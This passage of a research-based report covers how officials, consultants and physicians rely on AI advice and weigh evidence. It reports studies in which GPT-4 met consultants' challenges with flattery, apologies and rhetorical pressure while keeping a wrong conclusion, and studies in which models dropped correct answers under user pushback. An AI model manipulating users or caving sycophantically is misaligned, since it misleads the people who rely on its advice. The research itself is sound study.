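The people in these studies mostly had no responsibility for the policies they discussed and nothing to lose by changing their minds. Some researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people hold firm views. Officials often know the subject, and knowledge appears to help people resist persuasion a little. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Even the best-informed people in an online sample probably know much less than a transport economist, but a minister reading about an unfamiliar subject may know about as much as the average participant.

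The format also differs, because officials mostly read papers. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message moved readers by about seven points. These results don't show how much a forty-page paper would move them.

The largest difference is probably in the instructions. Nearly all of these models were told to persuade people of a fixed conclusion, whereas an agency would normally ask which option is best. The error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI policy advice is wrong. They are more relevant when somebody in a minister's office has already decided on free bus travel and asks a model to make the case for it, which is a common enough request in government.

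The finding most likely to carry over to officials is that people who don't check claims can't tell which are true. An official can't tell from a sentence alone whether school attendance rose by four points or by one. Officials can ask colleagues, check sources and send a paper back, but how much this helps depends on how often they do it when a text already seems convincing, which experiments on the public can't measure.

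## Experiments with professionals who work with AI advice

People who know a subject, and whose careers depend on their work, might catch more of an AI advisor's mistakes than online volunteers do. The best-known test of this took place in May and June 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants below managerial rank, and their performance could affect their annual bonuses. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported the results in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and *Organization Science* published a revised version in 2026.

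About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and answered 18 questions about it, on topics from customer segments to a press release. They worked without AI, with GPT-4 (then the most capable model available), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Consultants with GPT-4 answered about 12% more of the questions, worked about 25% faster and got better marks than those without it. The published version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an average quality gain of 32%. The working paper, which used two graders per answer instead of three, reported more than 40%.

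### A task built to defeat GPT-4

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional clothing company, Kleding, with three brands. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a recommendation of 500 to 750 words.

The researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and that GPT-4 would get wrong without a good deal of guidance. They started from a case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews and adjusted it over several rounds of testing. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but remarks in the accompanying interviews changed what its figures meant. Reading the two together led to a different conclusion than the spreadsheet alone. GPT-4 tended to miss this even when it had the instructions, the spreadsheet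 and the interviews.

| Brand task | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants who chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average mark for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, access to GPT-4 cut the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. (The abstract of the published version gives "19%", but its tables show percentage points.) The consultants trained in prompting did worst, although the gap between them and the untrained group could be chance (p = 0.08). The training at least did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Both AI groups finished with about half of their hour left, so they did not run out of time.

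The scores in the last row came from business students and from BCG consultants outside the experiment. They judged how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without being told which brand was right. Recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 17.9% higher than those written without it, and 25.1% higher if the consultant also had the training. The working paper called this measure "recommendation quality", and the published version calls it "subjective coherence quality". The second name is better, because 40% of the recommendations from consultants with both GPT-4 and training, the group that scored highest, were wrong.

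The published version also analyses right and wrong answers separately, and GPT-4 raised the scores of both. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and GPT-4 added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points. A wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 therefore scored about 7, compared with about 6 for a right one written without it. A chief executive choosing between two such recommendations on the quality of the argument would usually have picked the wrong brand.

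That comparison is rough. Only about 20 consultants answered wrongly without AI, so their average score is uncertain. Some consultants who answered wrongly with GPT-4 would have been right without it, and they may write better than people who answer wrongly unaided. The researchers adjusted for each person's score on a similar earlier task without AI, which removes some of this difference but perhaps not all. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 made right answers harder to tell from wrong ones. In the trained group, right answers scored about 0.7 points higher than wrong ones, much as they did without AI, but in the untrained group, wrong answers scored slightly higher.

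The researchers chose the brand task because GPT-4 failed on it, so the experiment can't show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. It also used only one such task, and the participants were early in their careers. A current model might well notice what the interviews implied. The lasting result is that consultants who could do the task unaided, and had time to spare, often followed a wrong analysis they were given.

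### When consultants challenged the model

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues, examines the conversations in which some of the consultants questioned GPT-4's analysis. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants tried to validate the output, for example by asking for a justification or pointing out an inconsistency. GPT-4 usually responded with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant kept questioning the output, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances about its effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The replies might include an admission of error, described as minor, or a suggestion that the consultant had failed to supply the data.

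The logs contained 4,339 prompts. If they all came from the 72 consultants, each wrote about 60, which is hard to do in half an hour. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants in the study at 244, the same number that had GPT-4 for the brand task. The prompts probably came from all 244, at about 18 each. If so, fewer than a third of the consultants tried to validate the analysis, and that may matter more than how GPT-4 responded to those who did.

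The researchers conclude that human oversight can trigger the persuasion it is meant to guard against. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because they did not randomly assign consultants to challenge GPT-4 or leave it unchallenged, and so had no comparison group for measuring the effect of a challenge. The consultants who pushed hardest may have been those who had already received the answers most resistant to correction. The researchers also decided which replies counted as persuasion, using categories from Aristotle. Under these categories, when a consultant asks to see a calculation, a reply full of figures counts as an appeal to logic or credibility.

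Downes, who writes about educational technology, makes a similar objection, that a model told to validate its answer responds much as a person would. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer, but this objection seems weaker, because 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same one of three brands. A more serious problem is that the task was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The same persistence would have been useful on a task it got right, and only a test with both kinds of task could show whether GPT-4 defends wrong answers more strongly than correct ones.

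### Whether newer models defend errors or give way

Later tests show that newer models can also back down too easily. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and then challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned correct answers while others strongly resisted, and their accuracy before the challenge did not by itself explain the difference. An official who tests answers by doubting them could therefore lead some models to abandon correct ones.

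In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) include the comparison group that the consultants' study lacked. They replayed the same conversations with and without one line of pushback, about 760,000 times in all, on eleven models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Some of the lines stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the answer without offering another. On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, a model's response to one type of pushback barely predicted its response to the other. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which GPT-5 mini changed its answer by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. The increases for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22 points, and the rate for Claude Opus 5 hardly changed under either type.

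Pushback moved models most on questions they already answered inconsistently, where its effect was almost 40 points larger than on questions they always answered the same way. Many policy choices are probably of this kind, with respectable arguments on several sides, so a minister who hints at a preferred option could influence the advice far more than an average score suggests.

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is either a correction or a mistake. Under pressure, one model reworked the problems and corrected its answers, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A test that counts only changed answers would rate both models as equally weak.

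The effect of challenging a model's answer depends heavily on what the user says. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of disagreeing from that of the information supplied with the disagreement. In one test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had given 81 wrong answers to factual questions and repeated them when asked again. Repeating the questions further corrected two of these answers, and neither starting a fresh chat nor offering the option to abstain corrected any. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%. Retrieved sentences that contained the answer corrected roughly 70%, while those without it corrected at most 12%. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative unsettled right answers but almost never corrected wrong ones.

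These were much weaker models than a government would buy today, and at least one of Huang and Zhang's could correct itself without help. Still, the official in Tran's experiment would have needed to know the answer, or find a source that contained it, before the challenge did any good. Giving a model a plausible but mistaken argument is worse than giving it none. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of suggesting wrong answers to models. Two cut performance by 11% and 7%, while the third, a written justification of the same error produced by another model, cut it by 34%. An official who pastes one chatbot's reasoning into another as an independent check may be passing on the mistake.

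Models seem to judge better when they compare positions neutrally than when a user argues with them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models often deferred to a user who challenged them in conversation, but frequently identified the right answer when they had to judge between the two positions side by side. When a model does disagree, the user may miss it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models correcting a false statement mixed agreement with disagreement in ways that hid the correction, and that they objected less when the statement was attributed to a textbook than when it was attributed to a friend.

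An official therefore can't tell whether a model's answer was right just from whether the model keeps or changes it when challenged. A kept answer is good evidence only if models keep wrong answers less often than right ones, and how often they keep wrong answers depends on the model, the question and the wording of the challenge.

### Two measures of reliance

The brand task shows what happens when an AI advisor is wrong. In ordinary use it is right some of the time, perhaps most of the time, and a person who rejected everything it said would lose the benefit. Researchers therefore measure two things, and both depend on knowing what the person would have answered alone:

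uptake of correct advice = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

resistance to wrong advice = cases where the person keeps the right answer / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI has 100% uptake and 0% resistance, and someone who never does has the reverse. Over-reliance shows up as low resistance, and a good user would score high on both.

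Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both effects in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After recording an answer, the physician saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages CORA had retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original answer.

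The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Of the physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They accepted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, so they were neither following CORA blindly nor ignoring it.

They may still have done slightly worse than CORA would have alone. Going by Chanda and colleagues' figures, CORA was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The questions don't match exactly, so the comparison is approximate. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model well behind the best available, and a stronger model would probably have widened the gap.

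A short calculation shows why the average gain was so large:

change in accuracy ≈ (share of cases where only the AI is right × uptake) − (share where only the person is right × (1 − resistance))

CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 of the 736 decisions (23.2%), and the physician was right and CORA wrong in 48 (6.5%). Physicians corrected their answers in 64.3% of the first group, which added 14.9 points to their accuracy, and changed right answers to wrong ones in 35.4% of the second, which subtracted 2.3 points. The net gain from these disagreements was 12.6 points. The measured improvement was 11.8 points because six more right answers turned wrong in the other decisions.

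Most of the benefit arose because cases where only the advisor was right were three and a half times as common as cases where only the physicians were right. If the same physicians took up and resisted advice at the same rates, but only the advisor was right in 10% of cases and only the physicians were right in 25%, they would gain 6.4 points and lose 8.9, and would do better without the advisor. At these rates, an advisor does harm once the cases where only the physicians are right are more than about 1.8 times as common as those where only the advisor is right.

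The consultants' experiment also allows a rough estimate of resistance. Assuming GPT-4 helped none of the consultants who would have been wrong alone, about 84% of those who would have been right alone stayed right with GPT-4, and 71% did with GPT-4 and training. These rates are somewhat higher than the physicians', but accuracy still fell because GPT-4 gave the consultants almost no correct advice to follow on the brand task.

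### When a citation seems to support the answer

The most striking result in the physicians' study was that physicians behaved very differently depending on whether they thought at least one of the passages CORA displayed supported its answer.

| Measure | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
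| Resistance to wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where it seemed to have support and in 2 of 25 where it didn't. The 95% confidence interval for how often they kept the right answer is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but its size is uncertain because there were so few decisions.

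It is less clear that the citations caused physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. After seeing CORA's answer, each physician decided whether the passages supported it. Physicians were told to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct, but those starting to find the answer plausible may have read the passages more generously. Unsure physicians would then be more likely to see support and more likely to switch, even if the citations had no influence. The questions on which a wrong answer seemed supported may also have been harder. An experiment could settle this by showing different people the same wrong answer with different passages attached.

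The physicians had good reason to take support seriously. On the 192 questions with three raters, most raters saw support for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85%) and for 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). Apparent support was therefore useful but fairly weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The odds that CORA was right were 7 to 1 overall, 13 to 1 with support and about 2 to 1 without it, so the absence of support was more informative than its presence.

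In the disagreements where one side was right and CORA seemed to have support, CORA was right in 121 cases and the physician in 23. A physician who always switched to CORA's answer in those cases would have been right far more often than one who never did. The low resistance was, in a sense, a side effect of following a sensible rule, and the physicians had no easy way to tell the 23 cases from the 121. But the rule is sensible only while the advisor is right more often than the person using it. In a field where the advisor was right less often, the same citations would lead people to give up right answers for wrong ones more often than the reverse.

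CORA drew its passages from a real collection, so checking whether a source exists would not have caught these errors. Specialists were told to judge whether each passage supported the answer, but even in their own field they often judged that passages supported a wrong answer.

### From consultants and physicians to policy work

The brand task looks much like policy advice. Participants had to write a short paper recommending one option to a decision-maker, based on a table of figures and qualitative material that changes how to read them. In the bus example, the equivalent of the interviews might be a note in which head teachers say that attendance rose because the school day had changed. The graders were also in much the same position as a minister, who sees the argument without knowing the answer.

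The answers are harder to check, however. BCG consultants could mark a choice of brand as right or wrong, and the dermatology questions came with an answer key. The question of whether a city should adopt free bus travel usually has no such key, so nobody can calculate uptake or resistance for the recommendation as a whole. An agency can calculate them for parts of the paper, such as a population figure, the finding of a cited evaluation or a forecast whose date has passed. People who handle those parts well may still be poor at judging which options the paper left out.

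Policy work also gives people fewer chances to notice that they are wrong. The physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so they could see every disagreement. An official who begins with an AI draft may never form a separate view, and so may have no right answer to defend. This could make resistance lower in government than in the physicians' study, although no experiment here compared the two ways of working. An agency also can't measure resistance from its normal files, because they don't record what the official would have written alone.

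Shorter deadlines would probably make the problem worse, because they leave less time to read the sources. But the consultants stopped with almost half an hour left, so more time would not necessarily lead to more checking. Officials may be more careful because they must answer for the result in public, or less careful because many write about subjects in which they have no training.

Finally, the physicians had to open and rate each passage, which few offices require of people who read briefings. The study therefore can't show whether seeing a footnote without reading the source, as a minister might, would have the same effect.

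## How officials and politicians respond to evidence and advice

Officials and politicians had settled ways of judging evidence long before they had AI advisors. If they trust advice more when it rests on large samples and sound methods, they will reject some wrong papers without checking any sources. But a wrong paper can persuade them as easily as a correct one if they respond mainly to a big number or a welcome conclusion.

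### Mayors who bought research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have wide powers over local policy. In one, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could then use them to buy the result of a real evaluation. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly US$36, and they revised their guesses when they saw the result.

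A standard model of how people should revise a belief, known as Bayesian updating, treats the new belief as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × study result

w = uncertainty of old belief / (uncertainty of old belief + uncertainty of study result)

A study deserves more weight when the reader was unsure to begin with and the study is precise, with uncertainty measured as statistical variance. The Brazilian officials gave the study about a third of the weight and their earlier view about two-thirds. They gave studies of more than 1,000 children roughly twice as much weight as studies of about 130, although Hjort and colleagues suspect that an ideal reader would have made the difference even larger. The officials gave studies from the United States and from developing countries the same weight.

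Individual officials responded very differently to the result. About 28% ignored it, 15% moved their beliefs away from it and 13% moved them past it. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured good news or results that confirmed their views, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule this out.

The other experiment tested whether research changes policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, a cheap measure supported by good evidence. In the control group, 32% of towns were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance that a town was doing so by 10 percentage points. Because only about 38% of the invited mayors came, the effect of being invited was about 4 points.

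Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well. If so, the mayors would have been just as ready to adopt a bad idea from the same people. They also had good reason to trust this session, which came from their own national association and researchers at well-known universities. The experiment didn't vary the source, so it can't show how much of the effect came from that trust.

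### Good news and statistical precision

Officials looked less careful in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), which surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were. They then saw new results, including a figure randomly set two points above or below their estimate. Some results came with a narrow confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies), some with a wide one and some with none.

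People revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to the width of the interval, although the evidence for this is noisier. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two habits together could lead readers to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reader with the same starting beliefs would, and to be too sure of their estimate. The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

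The two studies' findings on precision may differ partly because of how the information was presented. Vivalt and Coville found that people respond more sensibly to precision when they see sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, and the Brazilian officials saw sample sizes. Those officials also saw only the size and location of each study. A policy paper contains far more information, so readers may overlook the sample size.

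### What local officials recommend

That seems to have happened in a much larger experiment with American local government staff. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed pairs of hypothetical programmes on housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing to 1,713 participants and asked which programme, if any, they would recommend. A table described each programme on 15 points, from the evaluation method to the likely reaction of the city council, and the researchers varied the entries at random.

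| Change in the description | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Lower instead of higher cost | +5.7 |
| Can use existing processes | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (not significant) |

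A large effect helped a programme about as much when the evidence came from focus groups as when it came from a randomised experiment. It also made the evaluation seem more rigorous, even though the method was the same. Small and badly designed studies are more likely to produce exaggerated effects, so judging programmes by effect size favours the figures that most need checking. An AI advisor that picks the most striking figure from a weak study, or invents one, would make both the policy and the evidence look better.

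Participants were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table showed the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. For example, a rise from 10% to 15% is an increase of 50%, or of 5 percentage points. Both versions are true, so a fact-checker would pass either, and whoever drafts the paper chooses which to use.

Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, most were frontline staff or lower-level managers, and their choices had no real consequences. The experiment is better evidence about which features of a paper catch officials' attention than about what governments do. Spohn and colleagues also used a language model to help analyse nearly 16,000 research documents, and found that these seldom report costs, replications or political context, three things officials care about. An AI advisor can write a confident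 paragraph on any of these, but it will often have little research to base it on.

### Responding to size without judging it well

Officials who prefer programmes with large effects may still be poor at judging how large an effect is. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would spend on each of six hypothetical programmes. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcome that ultimately mattered or only an intermediate one. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 employees from 22 agencies took part in 2021.

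Toma and Bell combined the three features into a measure of impact in person-years and calculated how strongly valuations responded to it:

elasticity = percentage change in valuation / percentage change in impact

Someone with an elasticity of 1 would value a programme with ten times the impact ten times as highly. The employees' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued such a programme only about twice as highly. Members of the public were even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

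Some of this may reflect real preferences, since an official may value launching a programme however many people it reaches. But difficulty with the arithmetic seems to be a large part of the problem. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, and a calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person raised it by 0.20, using only numbers the employees already had.

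This also helps explain why officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment appeared so sensitive to programmes' effects. They saw programmes side by side, often with the effect described in words such as "slightly higher", and the comparison was between a large effect and none. They did not have to work out how much more a programme was worth if it reached 50,000 people for two years instead of 8,000 for five.

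An AI advisor could easily provide both aids, and an agency should probably want it to. But the aids make officials respond more to the stated impact, whether or not it is correct. If an advisor overstates how many people a scheme will reach, the cost per person will be too low, and that is the figure officials now find easiest to use.

### Evidence that fits the reader's views

Officials can also misread correct numbers. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). Participants saw a small table of results and had to say which of two conclusions it supported. Some saw a table about a cream for skin rashes, while others saw the same numbers in a table about the minimum wage.

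The researchers chose numbers that would mislead anyone who looked at the counts without working out the shares. Suppose, to use simpler figures, that the incomes of the poor rose in 200 of 300 places that increased the minimum wage, and in 90 of 120 places that did not. Incomes rose in 67% of the places that increased the wage and 75% of the others, so the table is evidence against the increase, even though the larger count of 200 might suggest that it helped.

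Accuracy was 65% on the skin-cream question and 45%, worse than guessing, on the minimum-wage question. Some of this gap may not be ideological, because the minimum-wage question described a more complicated study. The better evidence of bias is that people's mistakes depended on their politics. Those who favoured more equal incomes were less likely to read the table correctly when it showed the minimum wage hurting the poor, and those who accepted inequality were less likely to do so when it showed the opposite. People at the extremes were 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate than people in the middle when the data went against their views. These views made no difference to accuracy on the skin-cream question.

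Elected politicians have shown a similar but larger bias. In 2014, Danish city councillors compared satisfaction figures for two schools or two road maintenance suppliers. Among those with the strongest views for or against private provision, 84% to 98% picked the better performer when the figures favoured the sector they preferred, but only 38% to 61% did when the figures favoured the other. When the options were labelled "A" and "B" instead of public and private, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics.

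Giving councillors more evidence did not narrow the accuracy gap between those whose views fitted the figures and those whose views did not. In a further test on rehabilitation services, some councillors saw one set of figures and others saw three or five, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did best, the gap grew from 28 to 50 points with more evidence, mainly because councillors who liked the answer got better at finding it. The gap grew by roughly as much when the public provider did best, but that growth was not statistically significant. A department shouldn't expect to overcome a politician's resistance by having an AI advisor add more studies to a paper.

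Presentation can change a decision even when nobody misreads a number. Banuri and colleagues also asked staff to choose between two treatments for a disease that would infect 12,000 people. One would save 4,000 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the options were described as lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when the same options were described as deaths. The lives-saved version didn't state that everyone else would die, so the two versions weren't perfectly equivalent, but it's hard to explain such a large difference that way.

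Discussion seems to help with some of these problems. In a follow-up described by the World Bank, a small group of DFID staff answered alone and then again in pairs after talking. Accuracy on the table of results rose by 12%, but the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses hardly changed. Colleagues can correct each other's arithmetic, but if both have read the same description, they may not think to describe the outcomes the other way.

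### Deference and selective following

These biases matter for how an agency measures over-reliance, because an average acceptance rate doesn't distinguish automatic deference from selective following. Automatic deference means accepting whatever an advisor recommends, while selective following means accepting advice that fits one's existing beliefs, which may include a stereotype, and questioning the rest.

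Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 benefit claims as suspicious, 50 from immigrants and 50 from other claimants. One inspector accepts 80% of the flags on immigrants and 40% of the others, while a colleague accepts 60% of each, so both accept 60 flags. If each would have cleared all the claims without the tool, both have a resistance to wrong advice of 40%, even though only the first inspector treats immigrants worse. The first inspector's review, which should catch the tool's mistakes, makes their effects less equal.

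The remedies differ as well. More time and a duty to record their own answer before seeing the tool's might help inspectors who defer automatically. Inspectors who follow advice selectively already exercise independent judgement, but too little of it on advice they expect or welcome. An agency would therefore need to calculate resistance separately for wrong advice that its staff would expect or welcome and for wrong advice that they would not.

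Officials seem to follow research selectively rather than defer to it. The Brazilian officials gave their earlier views two-thirds of the weight, and the aid staff misread numbers in ways that favoured their politics. But both groups were reading research findings, and neither experiment compared advice from AI with the same advice from a person. Officials might defer more to a system that answers their own question in fluent prose. If its answers also lean towards the user's view, selective readers will get more of the advice they are least inclined to check.

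### What cities adopt

Officials' survey answers about what they would do may differ from what their organisations do. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. Most tested a new wording or design for a letter or email, for instance to get more people to pay a fine. The cities had helped design the trials, the changes were cheap, and staff received a short report and a presentation of the results.

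Cities adopted the tested change after 27% of trials. The rate was 30% when the estimated effect was positive and statistically significant, 25% when it was positive but not significant, and 25% when it was negative. On these figures, cities were only 1.2 times as likely to adopt a change that had clearly worked as one that had apparently made things worse.

Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the change in 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that altered an existing communication, but in only 6 of the 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. Academics and behavioural specialists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia, because an existing letter already has staff and a routine for sending it, and changing its wording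 takes little work. They did not assign trials to existing or new letters at random, but the gap remained when they compared trials within the same city and when they controlled for other features.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain this. Of 15 city staff who said they remembered the results years later, 14 recalled them correctly. City employees said that it would help them most in adopting successful changes if their leaders made those changes a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

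The contrast with Spohn and colleagues, who found that effect size matters most, is probably smaller than it seems. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest. That 21-point difference is close to the 28 points in the survey, but with only 73 trials it could be due to chance. The findings match more clearly on statistical significance, which had little influence in either study. Fit with existing practice helped in both, but much more when cities had to act than when officials filled in a survey.

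Inertia offers some protection against bad advice, since an agency may never act on a mistaken paper that calls for a new service. It offers much less when the advice is to change a sentence in a letter, an eligibility rule or a form that the agency already uses. Such changes look minor and may get little scrutiny, but they can affect everyone who receives the letter.

### Visible effort as a sign of care

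Before AI made polished writing easy to produce, a well-written paper was some evidence of the work behind it. Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Man vs. Machine*, using a model by the economist J. S. Gans. Writers know how much work they have done, but readers don't. Authors were more likely to take care in presenting research that deserved it, so readers could treat good presentation as a signal of quality.

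A signal of this kind works only while careless authors find it harder to produce than careful ones do. Suppose half the analysts in a department are careful and right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and right 50% of the time. If only the careful ones write polished papers, a minister can be 90% confident in a polished paper. If a language model then polishes everybody's papers, that figure falls to 70%, even though the analysts are no worse than before. The minister now trusts careful analysts too little and careless ones too much, which also weakens the incentive to be careful. Keenan and colleagues compare this to George Akerlof's account of a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so assume average quality.

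To test the argument, they recruited 366 people in eleven African and Asian countries between October 2023 and March 2024, mostly through the mailing lists and social media accounts of the International Food Policy Research Institute. Participants were highly educated users of research, including policymakers and academics. Each read a blog post, written by researchers or by GPT-4, about a research paper on food systems. A randomly assigned statement above the post credited it to either a team of researchers or AI, so some of the statements were false.

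| Actual author | Stated author | Average score (0 to 4) | Share rating the post high or very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Researchers | 2.97 | 70% |
| Researchers | AI | 2.91 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | Researchers | 2.77 | 54% |
| GPT-4 | AI | 2.91 | 65% |

These figures are approximate because every row after the first combines the first row's figures with effects that Keenan and colleagues estimated. Readers rated the GPT-4 posts clearly lower than the human ones when the statement credited researchers, but the difference disappeared when it credited AI. Keenan and colleagues conclude that readers rate a text lower when they are unsure who wrote it, and that disclosure removes this penalty. However, the improvement from disclosure was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only for the overall rating, not for the average scores.

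The explanation is also doubtful, because every reader saw a statement about the author, so nobody was left uncertain. The group that gave the lowest ratings had read a false statement. Perhaps they noticed something mechanical in a text that supposedly came from a team of experts, or expected more detail from such a team. An experiment on uncertainty would need a group that saw no statement about the author.

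Besides disclosing AI use, the AI statement said that the authors had "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and took full responsibility for it. This assurance of human care may itself have influenced readers. It also takes very little effort to give. The researchers in the experiment had only looked for glaring errors, and a department could print the same words above a paper that nobody had read.

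Keenan and colleagues call the GPT-4 posts "objectively of higher quality", by which they mean easier to read according to a formula based on word and sentence length. They didn't score the posts for accuracy, so the ratings can't show whether readers could tell a correct summary from a wrong one. The differences in ratings also didn't extend to plans to use the research. Readers were about equally likely to say that they would share the post, look up the studies or use it in a decision, whoever had written it and whatever the statement said.

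## Tests of how accurate AI policy work is

Checking whether a text is accurate requires either an expert judge or an answer key. An expert can assess a whole paper, including its emphasis, but good writing may persuade the expert too. Scoring against an answer key avoids that problem but works only for narrower questions.

### Briefing notes and evidence reviews

In *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (Safaei and Longo, 2024), two panels of retired senior officials scored briefing notes written by people, notes written by a language tool, and notes drafted by the tool and then edited by people. Only one panel knew that AI was involved. The study found that the tools couldn't write useful briefings on their own but might supplement an analyst's work. It came out in March 2024, so the tools probably dated from 2023 or earlier, and the findings are no guide to current models.

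The study's design has held up better than its result. Judges who don't know that AI wrote some of the notes can't mark those notes down for it, and comparing their marks with those of a panel that does know can show how much the knowledge matters. But Safaei and Longo tested whether AI analysis was plausible, persuasive and useful, and a note can seem all three and still be wrong. A retired official can tell whether a note answers the minister's question, but would have to look up the number of under-18s to know whether the note has it right.

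*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), a comparison for two British government departments, looked more closely at content. Two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They worked between January and March 2024, with the same briefing and the same rules on which studies to include. One used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two tools for finding papers, Elicit and Consensus, while the other used no AI.

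| Phase | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

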